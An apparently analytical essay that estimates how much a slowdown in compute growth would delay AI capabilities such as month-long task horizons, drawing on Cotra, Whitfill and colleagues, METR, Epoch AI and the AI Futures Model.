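The 40-year delay is far longer than any in the tables because the baseline was already slow and the milestone was 25 years away, so the difference in growth had decades to accumulate. Under the formula, 25 years becomes 65 if progress slows to about 38% of normal speed. This comparison is rough, because the superforecasters also expected a much cheaper largest run in the mid-2020s and faster algorithmic progress. They expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimates had already passed that figure in 2023.

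The formulas also become less reliable for distant milestones because baseline growth cannot continue at the same rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of US GDP in 2021 at $233 billion. If the largest training run costs $1 billion now and that cost grows 3.5× per year, it would pass $233 billion in a little over four years. Under Cotra's cap, spending could then grow only as fast as the economy. Algorithmic progress may also reach a limit, and the Direct Approach model caps total algorithmic improvement at a median of about five orders of magnitude.

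These caps explain some of the late dates in Cotra's forecast. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* finds that the evolution anchor reaches a 50% chance only around 2090, while all the others reach it by 2060. In her model, prices and algorithms have reached their limits by late in the century, and only GDP growth makes larger training runs affordable. A slump in the 2020s could delay such a distant milestone very little, provided spending still reached the cap long before then.

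### The weak assumption

In both Cotra's model and the Direct Approach, algorithmic efficiency depends only on the date, up to a limit. This means that, in both models, researchers find the same improvements in the same years whether compute grows 5× per year or not at all. This assumption makes it possible to subtract the lost compute and leave everything else unchanged, but it is the least plausible part of the calculation.

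Epoch AI describes three possible sources of algorithmic progress: theoretical insights that researchers can use right away, ideas that start to work only once hardware allows a large enough scale, and better methods found by running many experiments, which takes compute. In fields as different as chess programs and mathematical optimization, better algorithms have contributed about as much as better hardware. The second and third sources would explain this match because both depend on hardware, but theoretical insights alone would not. Epoch AI considers this argument speculative and accepts it only tentatively.

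If it is even partly right, halting compute growth would also slow the 0.48 OOMs per year that the formulas hold fixed, so the delays above are too short.

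## How much longer is the delay if better algorithms also depend on compute?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models better algorithms as the result of experiments that require compute, rather than assuming that algorithms improve on a fixed schedule. In this model, a company that loses compute trains smaller models and also finds fewer algorithmic improvements to train them with. Halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon.

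### From two equations to one rule

The first equation relates time horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. F can be any smooth function. Let g stand for a growth rate, measured as the yearly change in the natural logarithm, so that 5× per year is g = 1.61. Growth rates of multiplied quantities then add up, and the first equation becomes

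g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A)

Here γ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

The second equation replaces the fixed schedule for algorithms. It is a law of idea production that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experiment compute. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments speed up research, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

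g_A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Growth in experiment compute raises this rate, while past progress lowers it. If experiment compute grows steadily, the two effects come into balance. When algorithms improve too fast, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows down. When they improve too slowly, progress speeds up. The rate settles where β × g_A = λ × g_E, or

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Economists call this the steady state. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of R&D compute, then both grow at the rate of R&D compute as a whole, g_R. Substituting into the first equation gives

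g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R

The last step relies on data. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. (Whitfill and colleagues estimated this compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used.) If g_Y and g_R are both constant, γ must be constant too, so F is a power law. As long as F remains a power law, time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

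For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues use γ ≈ 0.454 and λ/β ≈ 0.95. With these values, ten times as much R&D compute means ten times as much training compute and, eventually, algorithms that are 8.9 times as efficient. Effective compute therefore rises 89-fold, and the time horizon becomes 7.7 times as long.

This rule makes the delay easier to calculate because the rate of algorithmic progress, the least certain input in the earlier formulas, cancels out. A forecaster needs only the growth rate of compute before and after the cut. If training and experiment compute both grow 5× per year (0.70 OOMs), a one-time tenfold shortfall in both eventually causes a delay of 1/0.70 = 1.4 years, or 17 months. When algorithms improved 3× per year on a fixed schedule, the same shortfall in training compute caused a delay of ten months.

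### Adding human researchers

Researchers also contribute to algorithmic progress, so Whitfill and colleagues tried a second version of the law that includes human labor, L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

They set α, the weight of labor, at 0.67 and assume that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× per year. Halving compute growth then reduces time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small, even though labor has twice the weight of experiment compute, because labor doesn't affect training compute and staff has grown so much more slowly than compute that it accounts for little of past growth.

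Whitfill and colleagues' conclusion that human labor changes their predictions only slightly holds for a halving, but labor makes a larger difference in a deeper cut. The table below applies their equations to a developer whose R&D compute grows 5× per year in the baseline. Its entries are slowdown factors for a lasting cut.

| Growth of R&D compute after the cut | Algorithms improve 3× per year regardless | Algorithms depend on compute alone | Algorithms depend on compute and staff |
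|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× per year (growth rate halves) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.5× per year (R&D budget stays flat) | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| No growth | 2.5 | Progress stops | 8 |

The last column assumes that hiring continues as before. A company short of money would probably hire fewer people too. If staff growth fell in the same proportion as compute growth, the third column would apply instead.

The difference is large even for a temporary slump. If R&D compute stops growing for three years, the delay is 1.8 years if algorithms improve on a fixed schedule, 2.6 years if they depend on compute and staff, and three years if they depend on compute alone.

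### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, the logarithm of time horizon should be a linear function of the logarithm of training compute for models trained with the same algorithms. The slope should be the same for each set of algorithms, however good they are.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes several sizes that the developer trained in nearly the same way. For the Llama models, they measured time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. For the rest, they inferred time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They fitted one slope to the resulting 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

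The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, so the largest, with 405 billion parameters, had too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would have produced an equally good model under an ideal balance of size and data. This raised the R² to 0.949.

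They do not consider this decisive. The data come from only two model families and, even after the adjustment, show some sign of diminishing returns at the top. A constant γ would also fit other models of progress.

A more serious limitation is that the test covers only the first equation. The model differs from Cotra's on where better algorithms come from, and comparing models with the same algorithms cannot show this. Historical trends do not show it either, because compute, staff and algorithmic efficiency all grew fairly steadily between 2019 and 2025. A model in which algorithms depend on compute therefore fits about as well as one in which they depend on the date. Their predictions would diverge only if compute growth changed sharply.

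The test does yield an estimate of algorithmic progress of about 3.5× per year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×. The estimate comes from using γ to calculate how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed time horizons, then factoring out the growth in training compute. This estimate is close to the 3× that researchers found for pre-training alone, but it also includes later phases of training.

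### A forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

To forecast time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues multiplied projected compute growth by the past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth. They used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. After 2030, they assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that price-performance would keep improving as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward.

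If better algorithms also depend on compute, AI can first do one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It reaches 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than projected from the trend. For one-week tasks at 50% reliability, the delay is only two years.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens during the period of slow growth. On the old seven-month trend, going from one-week to one-month tasks takes about 14 months. In the forecast, the delay grows by two years between those milestones, so the same step takes a little over three years. Requiring higher reliability has a similar effect, because every model has a shorter time horizon at 80% reliability than at 50% and so models reach any given length later. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates this difference at around a year on the long-run trend. In the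 forecast, this one-year difference adds three years to the delay.

Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed γ to fall as compute rises, the model fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (an R² of 0.972), and one-week tasks arrived seven years late instead of two, because each further doubling of the time horizon takes more compute than the last. Suppose growth in compute falls from 0.70 to 0.35 OOMs per year. A milestone that requires one more OOM of compute arrives 1.4 years late, but if diminishing returns raise the requirement to two OOMs, it arrives 2.9 years late. Whitfill and colleagues therefore regard their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish, and as an upper bound if returns increase.

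The jump from two to seven years comes from a slight bend in the data for two model families, so it is better evidence of the forecast's fragility than of the likely delay. Whitfill and colleagues call their spending scenario mainly illustrative, and OpenAI has raised its compute plans since September 2025.

### Recalibrating to 2026

The forecast also assumed a slower baseline than recent data suggest. METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons in January with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks accounts for part of this difference, because the old set gave 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes the change as growth of about 10× per year, compared with about 3× before 2024, and *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* uses a doubling time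 of four months.

That post counts a month of work as 167 hours, so going from a 16-hour time horizon to a one-month one takes about 3.4 doublings. The last two columns of the table below come from simple arithmetic on this figure, not from a published forecast.

| Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours | Time if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 22 months | 44 months |
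| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 15 months | 29 months |
| Four months | 13.5 months | 27 months |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 10 months | 20 months |

At a four-month doubling time, halving compute growth delays the ability to complete month-long tasks by 13.5 months. The delay is shorter when baseline progress is faster because the slowdown has fewer remaining months to stretch.

The starting point is doubtful, given METR's warning about values above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest. As models succeed on nearly all the tasks, the results also depend more on the method of analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one modeling mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

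Doubling times seem more reliable than time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true starting point were 7 or 37 hours instead of 16, the delay in the four-month case would be about 18 or 9 months, respectively. The reanalysis could not test whether METR's more skilled participants had worked on the harder tasks, which would also affect the doubling time.

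Time has also passed since METR posted its warning in May 2026. If the best model then had a time horizon of 16 hours, and time horizons kept doubling every four months, the best model would reach about 51 hours by the end of November. That would leave 1.7 doublings, and halving compute growth would cause a delay of about seven months.

Evidence from real work points the other way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, reports that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their time horizon must therefore be around three hours or less. Going from three hours to a work-month takes 5.8 doublings. At four months per doubling, halving compute growth would delay that milestone by almost two years. The doubling time may also be longer than four months, because Naam finds that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's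 internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

The faster baseline changes the published forecast more than any of these corrections. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projects month-long tasks by the end of 2027 on the recent trend. In the scenario based on OpenAI's plans, compute growth slows only from 2028, so this milestone would arrive before the slowdown and its four-year delay would disappear. The slowdown would instead delay longer tasks. A work-year is 3.6 doublings beyond a work-month, which would take about 14 months at the recent pace.

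The recent speedup in the trend is also hard to reconcile with the model. If time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, compute growth must have risen by three-quarters for the doubling time to fall from seven months to four. Training compute shows no sign of this, though experiment compute may have grown faster. *METR Time Horizons* instead predicts that the pace will fall again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending. If this is right, the recent trend includes a temporary boost, and the delay from a later cut would be closer to the figures for the slower trends.

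### How quickly do algorithms respond?

The simple rule assumes that algorithmic progress reaches its new steady state as soon as compute growth changes. Whitfill and colleagues justify this by noting that the adjustment has a half-life of a few months when compute grows at its past rate, and somewhat longer in a slowdown. They also admit that companies need time to turn new compute into better algorithms and finished models.

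The second equation gives the size of this effect, which depends on λ itself as well as on the ratio λ/β. Suppose λ = 1 and compute grows 5× per year in the baseline. If that growth rate halves, algorithmic progress takes about six months to get halfway to its new, lower rate. In the meantime, researchers find more improvements than the simple rule assumes. Month-long tasks that were 13.5 months away would arrive after about 23 months instead of 27, a delay of about 9 months instead of 13.5. With a smaller λ, algorithms respond more slowly and the delay is even shorter.

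The difference is clearer if compute stops growing entirely. Under the simple rule, algorithmic progress then ends at once, whereas under the full equation, researchers with constant experiment compute keep finding improvements at a declining rate. That rate halves in about seven months and falls to 17% of its initial value after three years. Over those three years, algorithms still improve about fivefold, compared with nearly a hundredfold in the baseline.

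At the end of a three-year stop, the developer is therefore about 2.5 years behind. Algorithmic progress takes longer than compute growth to return to its old rate, so the delay keeps growing toward three years. The simple rule gives the right delay for distant milestones but overstates it for near ones.

Another simplification is that training and experiments keep fixed shares of R&D compute. Whitfill and colleagues show that their rule would also hold with changing shares if the ratio of experiment to training compute matched λ/β, which is about 1. But elsewhere they assume that training takes a tenth of R&D compute, which makes the ratio 9. With that split, a company could double the compute for its next training run by cutting experiment compute by a ninth, which would postpone part of the delay.

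### What if AI does part of the research?

The model leaves out AI labor. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more compute. Their model would no longer apply if that happened.

The evidence that AI already speeds up research comes mostly from METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR adds in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence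 Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, so METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute was not the cause does not refute it. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing their ideas. He models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, AI would have to multiply research labor by 3.5 to double the pace of progress, whereas doubling both labor and compute would have the same effect. After accounting for the additional compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If he is right, a funding cut would remove much of what has sped up Anthropic's research.

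According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR did not find experiment compute to be a significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. That finding concerns a company whose compute is still growing, so it is weak evidence about a company whose budget has been cut.

In the version of the law with human labor, total research labor would have to grow about 8× per year instead of 1.6× for AI labor to completely cancel a halving of compute growth. Taken literally, the self-reports of Anthropic's staff are in that region. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff described themselves as about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a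 few months earlier. Such self-reports are poor evidence, and people who feel 12 times as productive at their own tasks may not produce 12 times as much research.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The researchers evidently see AI labor as a partial substitute for compute. But the agents also run on chips, so a company whose compute stopped growing would have to choose between running more agents and running more of the experiments they propose.

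## How strongly does algorithmic progress depend on compute?

Whitfill and colleagues' model covers only the experiments that researchers need to find better methods. But a shortage of compute also reduces what a company gains from the methods it already has, because some of them save a lot of compute only in very large training runs.

### Methods that work better at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the main evidence on scale. For this paper, a team at MIT trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. The pre-training study that found progress of about 3× per year implies that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, the improvements the MIT team tested produced a combined gain of only 7.9×. This is less than the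 21.7× obtained by multiplying their separate gains, because the methods overlap.

The team then looked for methods whose advantage grows with compute. It compared Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with LSTMs, which they replaced, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Later refinements to the Transformer, by contrast, helped about equally at every size.

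If these curves continue to a typical 2023 training run of 1.3×10²² FLOP, the Transformer's advantage is 352×. Dividing compute better between larger models and more training text contributes another 3.7×, which the team calculated from published formulas. Everything else contributes 2.6×. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360×, and the first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of that in logarithmic terms.

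That is a long extrapolation, since the final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs and reached roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 run. If the difference between the two curves' slopes is 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485× to 35,860×, though the two algorithmic changes still account for most of it. The experiments also cover only pre-training.

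If the finding is right, some measured algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute. Suppose developers had discovered nothing since the Transformer but kept training larger models. The models' efficiency would still rise by about 63% per year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to earlier Transformers. If training compute stopped growing, this part of measured progress would stop immediately, even if researchers could run as many experiments as before.

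Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect, using figures that differ somewhat from the MIT paper's current ones. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every seven months as compute grew. With training compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled every 13 months (1.9× per year). Almost all of that slower progress comes from the switch to Transformers. The rate would differ if compute were held at another level.

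Scale could matter even more than this. The MIT team counted "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites studies that found gains of 7× and 20×, with larger gains at higher compute. Reinforcement learning also seems to work poorly on small models, but nobody has measured how its benefits change with scale.

### Research effort in the AI Futures Model

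The AI Futures Project concentrates on experiments. Its model bends METR's time-horizon trend downward if compute or staff grow more slowly, and upward if AI speeds up research. Experiment compute affects algorithms through research effort. Roughly,

research effort = experiments completed × value of each experiment

The number of experiments depends on experiment compute and on human and AI coding labor, and the value of each experiment depends on research taste. The model uses the same formulas throughout, but different inputs drive progress at different stages. Until the Automated Coder arrives, AI mainly adds coding labor. After that, improvements in research taste matter more, because additional coders increasingly have to wait for compute. Even unlimited coding labor would raise research effort by at most about 15×.

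The model's estimate, based on interviews and surveys, is that ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5 times. This is an elasticity of 0.40 (the base-10 logarithm of 2.5). By the same estimate, a sudden tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.5.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, has used this estimate to work out how much of the growth in research effort comes from compute:

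- **Experiment compute** grows about 3× per year, and the model has this slowing to 2× by 2030. With an elasticity of 0.40, it raises research effort 1.55× per year now and 1.32× per year in 2030. Lifland uses 1.4×.
- **Human labor** grows about 2× per year, slowing to 1.5×. The authors estimate that 100 times as many coders would double research effort. Lifland raises this to a tripling to allow for other research staff, which gives an elasticity of 0.24. Labor then raises research effort 1.18× per year now and 1.10× in 2030, and he uses 1.15×.

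Since the two contributions multiply, he compares their logarithms:

ln 1.4 / (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) = 0.34 / 0.48 ≈ 70%

If experiment compute stopped growing while hiring continued, research effort would grow at about 30% of its usual rate. This estimate leaves out AI labor. More AI labor would make progress less dependent on growth in compute, but it would also leave more coders waiting for the same chips. Lifland thinks these effects might roughly cancel.

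Interview opinions are weak evidence for such an important number. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest inferring it from spending instead. If a company spends its research budget well, another dollar adds the same amount to research effort whichever input it buys, and each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, its elasticity would be about 0.67.

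The table below applies the same growth rates, 3× per year for compute and 2× for labor, to four sets of weights. The last column depends only on the ratio of the two weights.

| Source of the weights | Experiment compute | Labor | Share of growth due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending | 0.67 | 0.33 | 76% |
| AI Futures Project | 0.40 | 0.24 | 73% |
| Tadepalli | 0.45 | 0.55 | 56% |
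| Whitfill and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.67 | 44% |

So experiment compute accounts for roughly half to three-quarters of the growth in research effort. The spending figure is rough because some of the remaining money goes to final training runs, and companies may misjudge what they need.

### Why progress slows gradually

As in Whitfill and colleagues' full equation, algorithmic progress slows only gradually when compute stops growing, because the company can still run as many experiments as before.

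Cunningham and colleagues derive an equation for this from the kind of growth law that Whitfill and colleagues use. In the notation of that law,

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ × g_F − β × g_A

where g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_F is the growth rate of research effort. A stop in compute growth reduces g_F at once, but g_A falls gradually until the two terms on the right balance again.

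With Lifland's figures, research effort grows about 61% per year before the stop and 15% per year after it. Taking λ as 1, the equation gives the following path:

| Years after compute stops growing | Algorithmic progress, as a share of its old rate | Average since the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 87% |
| 3 | 55% | 72% |
| 5 | 46% | 63% |
| 12 | 34% | 49% |

The last line agrees with Lifland's own rough estimate that progress averages about half its normal rate over the first 12 years.

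The rate of algorithmic progress takes almost four years to halve here, compared with about seven months in the earlier calculation based on Whitfill and colleagues' equations. In that calculation, research effort grew as fast as compute, at 5× per year. The more progress has relied on rapidly growing inputs, the sooner it slows when their growth stops. With an elasticity of 0.40, research relies much less on compute, so the rate declines more slowly.

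We can now add the effects of scale and lost experiments to the earlier example, in which training compute grows 5× per year, algorithms improve 3× per year, and compute then stops growing for three years. For the scale effect, we use Forethought's rate of algorithmic progress at constant training compute, which is 1.9× per year.

| Effect of compute on algorithms | Delay at the end of the three years |
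|---|---|
| None | 1.8 years |
| Fewer experiments | 2.1 years |
| Smaller gains at constant scale | 2.3 years |
| Both | 2.5 years |

In the second row, the delay keeps growing after the stop and eventually reaches 2.6 years. The differences between the rows are modest because most of the delay in this example comes from training compute itself. They would be larger if algorithms normally improved 10× per year instead of 3×.

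### Can researchers replace compute?

Constant elasticities work reasonably well for small changes. After a deep cut, progress depends heavily on whether researchers can make up for missing compute, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, a company uses σ% more compute per researcher. Compute and labor are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute, and when σ is zero, an additional researcher is useless without additional compute.

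Suppose compute and labor start with equal weight in research effort, and experiment compute falls tenfold while staff stays the same. Research effort falls to 46% of its old level if σ is 2.58, to 32% if σ is 1, and to 10% if σ is zero.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found support for both ends of this range in 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they compared each company's compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, because ideas for a larger model may need larger tests, and the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

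The estimates differ because some use the price of a FLOP and others use the cost of an experiment at full scale. If the price of a FLOP halves in a year while the largest training run grows fivefold, a full-scale experiment costs 2.5 times as much. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. This suggests that they were substituting compute for labor if compute was getting cheaper, but that the two are complements if it was getting more expensive, since companies apparently could not do without it.

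These data cannot settle which description fits, though better data might. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. In the version with experiments, this means assuming that the number of frontier-size experiments a company can run never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. In the other version, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, and the lower value does not support substitution.

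Their paper asks whether AI could rapidly improve itself with a fixed supply of compute, so its results have different implications for a slump in investment. In the version of the model that includes experiments, research effort depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute. If a spending cut reduces both equally, the company can run as many full-size experiments as before, each on a smaller model, and research effort doesn't fall. The estimate least favorable to AI-driven acceleration therefore implies the least delay from a general cut in compute, provided that methods developed on smaller models are still useful. A company that cut experiments to protect its training runs would do much worse.

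More recent work has not settled this question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves bottlenecks in experiment compute to future research. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to randomly vary how much labor and compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

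### Would scarcity make research more efficient?

All these estimates come from companies whose compute has grown every year. With less compute, researchers would have good reason to run smaller tests, abandon weak ideas earlier and look for methods that need less of it. The AI Futures Model does not include a shift toward less compute-intensive research, and Lifland mentions this omission as one reason progress after the Automated Coder might be faster than the model predicts.

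Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, provides the best evidence that good ideas can take little compute to develop. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Nine took almost none, mostly because they made existing calculations more efficient without changing the result. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100 GPUs. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

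The Transformer took only about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, on a single machine with eight GPUs. But if the MIT team is right, most of its value appeared only in much larger training runs. Algorithmic progress can therefore depend heavily on compute even when discovering a method takes little. Small experiments may also be an unreliable way to find good methods, since a method that is excellent at large scale can look ordinary in them.

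Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of confirming that methods work on large models. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount required grew about 2.5× per year. On that trend, the typical one would take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 and use around 1,000 H100s. A company with 100,000 H100s for experiments could run 100 such projects at once, so even a compute freeze would rarely make a particular idea impossible to test. It would limit how many ideas the company could test, but the effect of that limit can't be measured from a list of successful ideas.

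Barnett considers it plausible that compute scarcity would redirect research, but he did not test this. DeepSeek, which works under US export controls on AI chips, developed five of the 17 innovations he lists for its model. That is consistent with the idea, though he warns that developers tend to cite their own work.

Cunningham and colleagues give another reason to expect adaptation. Past improvements may favor large training runs because developers expected ever more compute and looked for methods that would use it. Under a long-term constraint, they might instead look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. A lasting slump would then do less harm than the historical dependence on scale suggests.

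Redirecting research takes time, so this argument is weaker for a slump of a year or two. The resulting methods may also be less useful once large training runs resume. Forethought cites a finding that filtering training text helps when compute is limited but hurts when there is enough compute.

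## How far could the chips already installed carry frontier training?

If investment stopped, AI companies would still have the chips they had bought or rented, and the largest known training run used only a small fraction of those chips. Developers could therefore keep training larger models for a while without new chips.

### How much compute is there?

Epoch AI counts installed compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), multiplying the number of chips of each type by their peak speed relative to an H100. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, three times the total a year earlier. Installation takes time, so about 16 million H100e were running by then if the usual lag is one quarter, or 12 million if it is two.

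Companies therefore bought about 13 million H100e in 2025. If purchases grow 2.5× in 2026, in line with the trend since 2024, they will add 33 million and bring the total to about 53 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports similar growth in compute capacity, 2.6× in a year. Purchase growth may have slowed somewhat since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence for a slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

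These totals are rough. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have 90% intervals that span about a factor of two. H100e is also based on rated speed, and newer chips can do more real work than their rating suggests. For example, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in the year that compute grew 2.6×.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column below shows how many Grok 4-sized training runs each developer could have completed in 100 days with all its chips, again assuming 40% of an H100's peak speed.

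| Developer | Compute in use (million H100e) | 90% interval | Grok 4-sized runs in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 12 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 8 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4 |

Together the five used 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running.

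### How long could a fixed fleet keep up?

Training compute has been growing 5× per year, so the capacity to repeat Grok 4 twelve times does not leave much room for growth. The next table shows the largest run that various sets of chips could complete in 100 days, and when training runs would reach that size if they kept growing 5× per year from Grok 4 in July 2025.

| Chips used for one run | Million H100e | Size of run (FLOP) | Trend reaches this size |
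|---|---|---|---|
| Largest data center, Colossus 2 | 1.5 | 5×10²⁷ | End of 2026 |
| OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 | 1.7 | 6×10²⁷ | Early 2027 |
| Meta's Hyperion data center, due by January 2028 | 3.7 | 1.3×10²⁸ | Mid-2027 |
| OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2026, if it quadruples | 7 | 2.4×10²⁸ | End of 2027 |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2026 | 53 | 1.8×10²⁹ | Early 2029 |

OpenAI's fleet quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects about the same in 2026. If the fleet then stopped growing, OpenAI could keep its training runs growing on trend for about another year, by the end of which a single run would need every chip. In practice the limit would come much sooner, because about half of OpenAI's compute served customers in 2025 and most of the rest goes to experiments.

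Changing the assumptions makes little difference. Developers could let the run last 200 days instead of 100, or use 8-bit arithmetic, which can be up to twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here. Each change doubles the size of the run and postpones the dates by only five months.

These dates show when a developer would fall behind the trend, but progress would continue after them. A company can keep training new models on the same chips, with better methods each time, and the existing fleets are large. According to Epoch AI, a lab with one million H100e could simultaneously do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

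### Could the leading developers take over other chips?

More than half of the world's AI compute is outside the five leading developers. Some of it runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Meta's and Google's users, and some serves smaller AI companies and other cloud customers. A leading developer could keep growing during a slump by renting a larger share of the world's compute.

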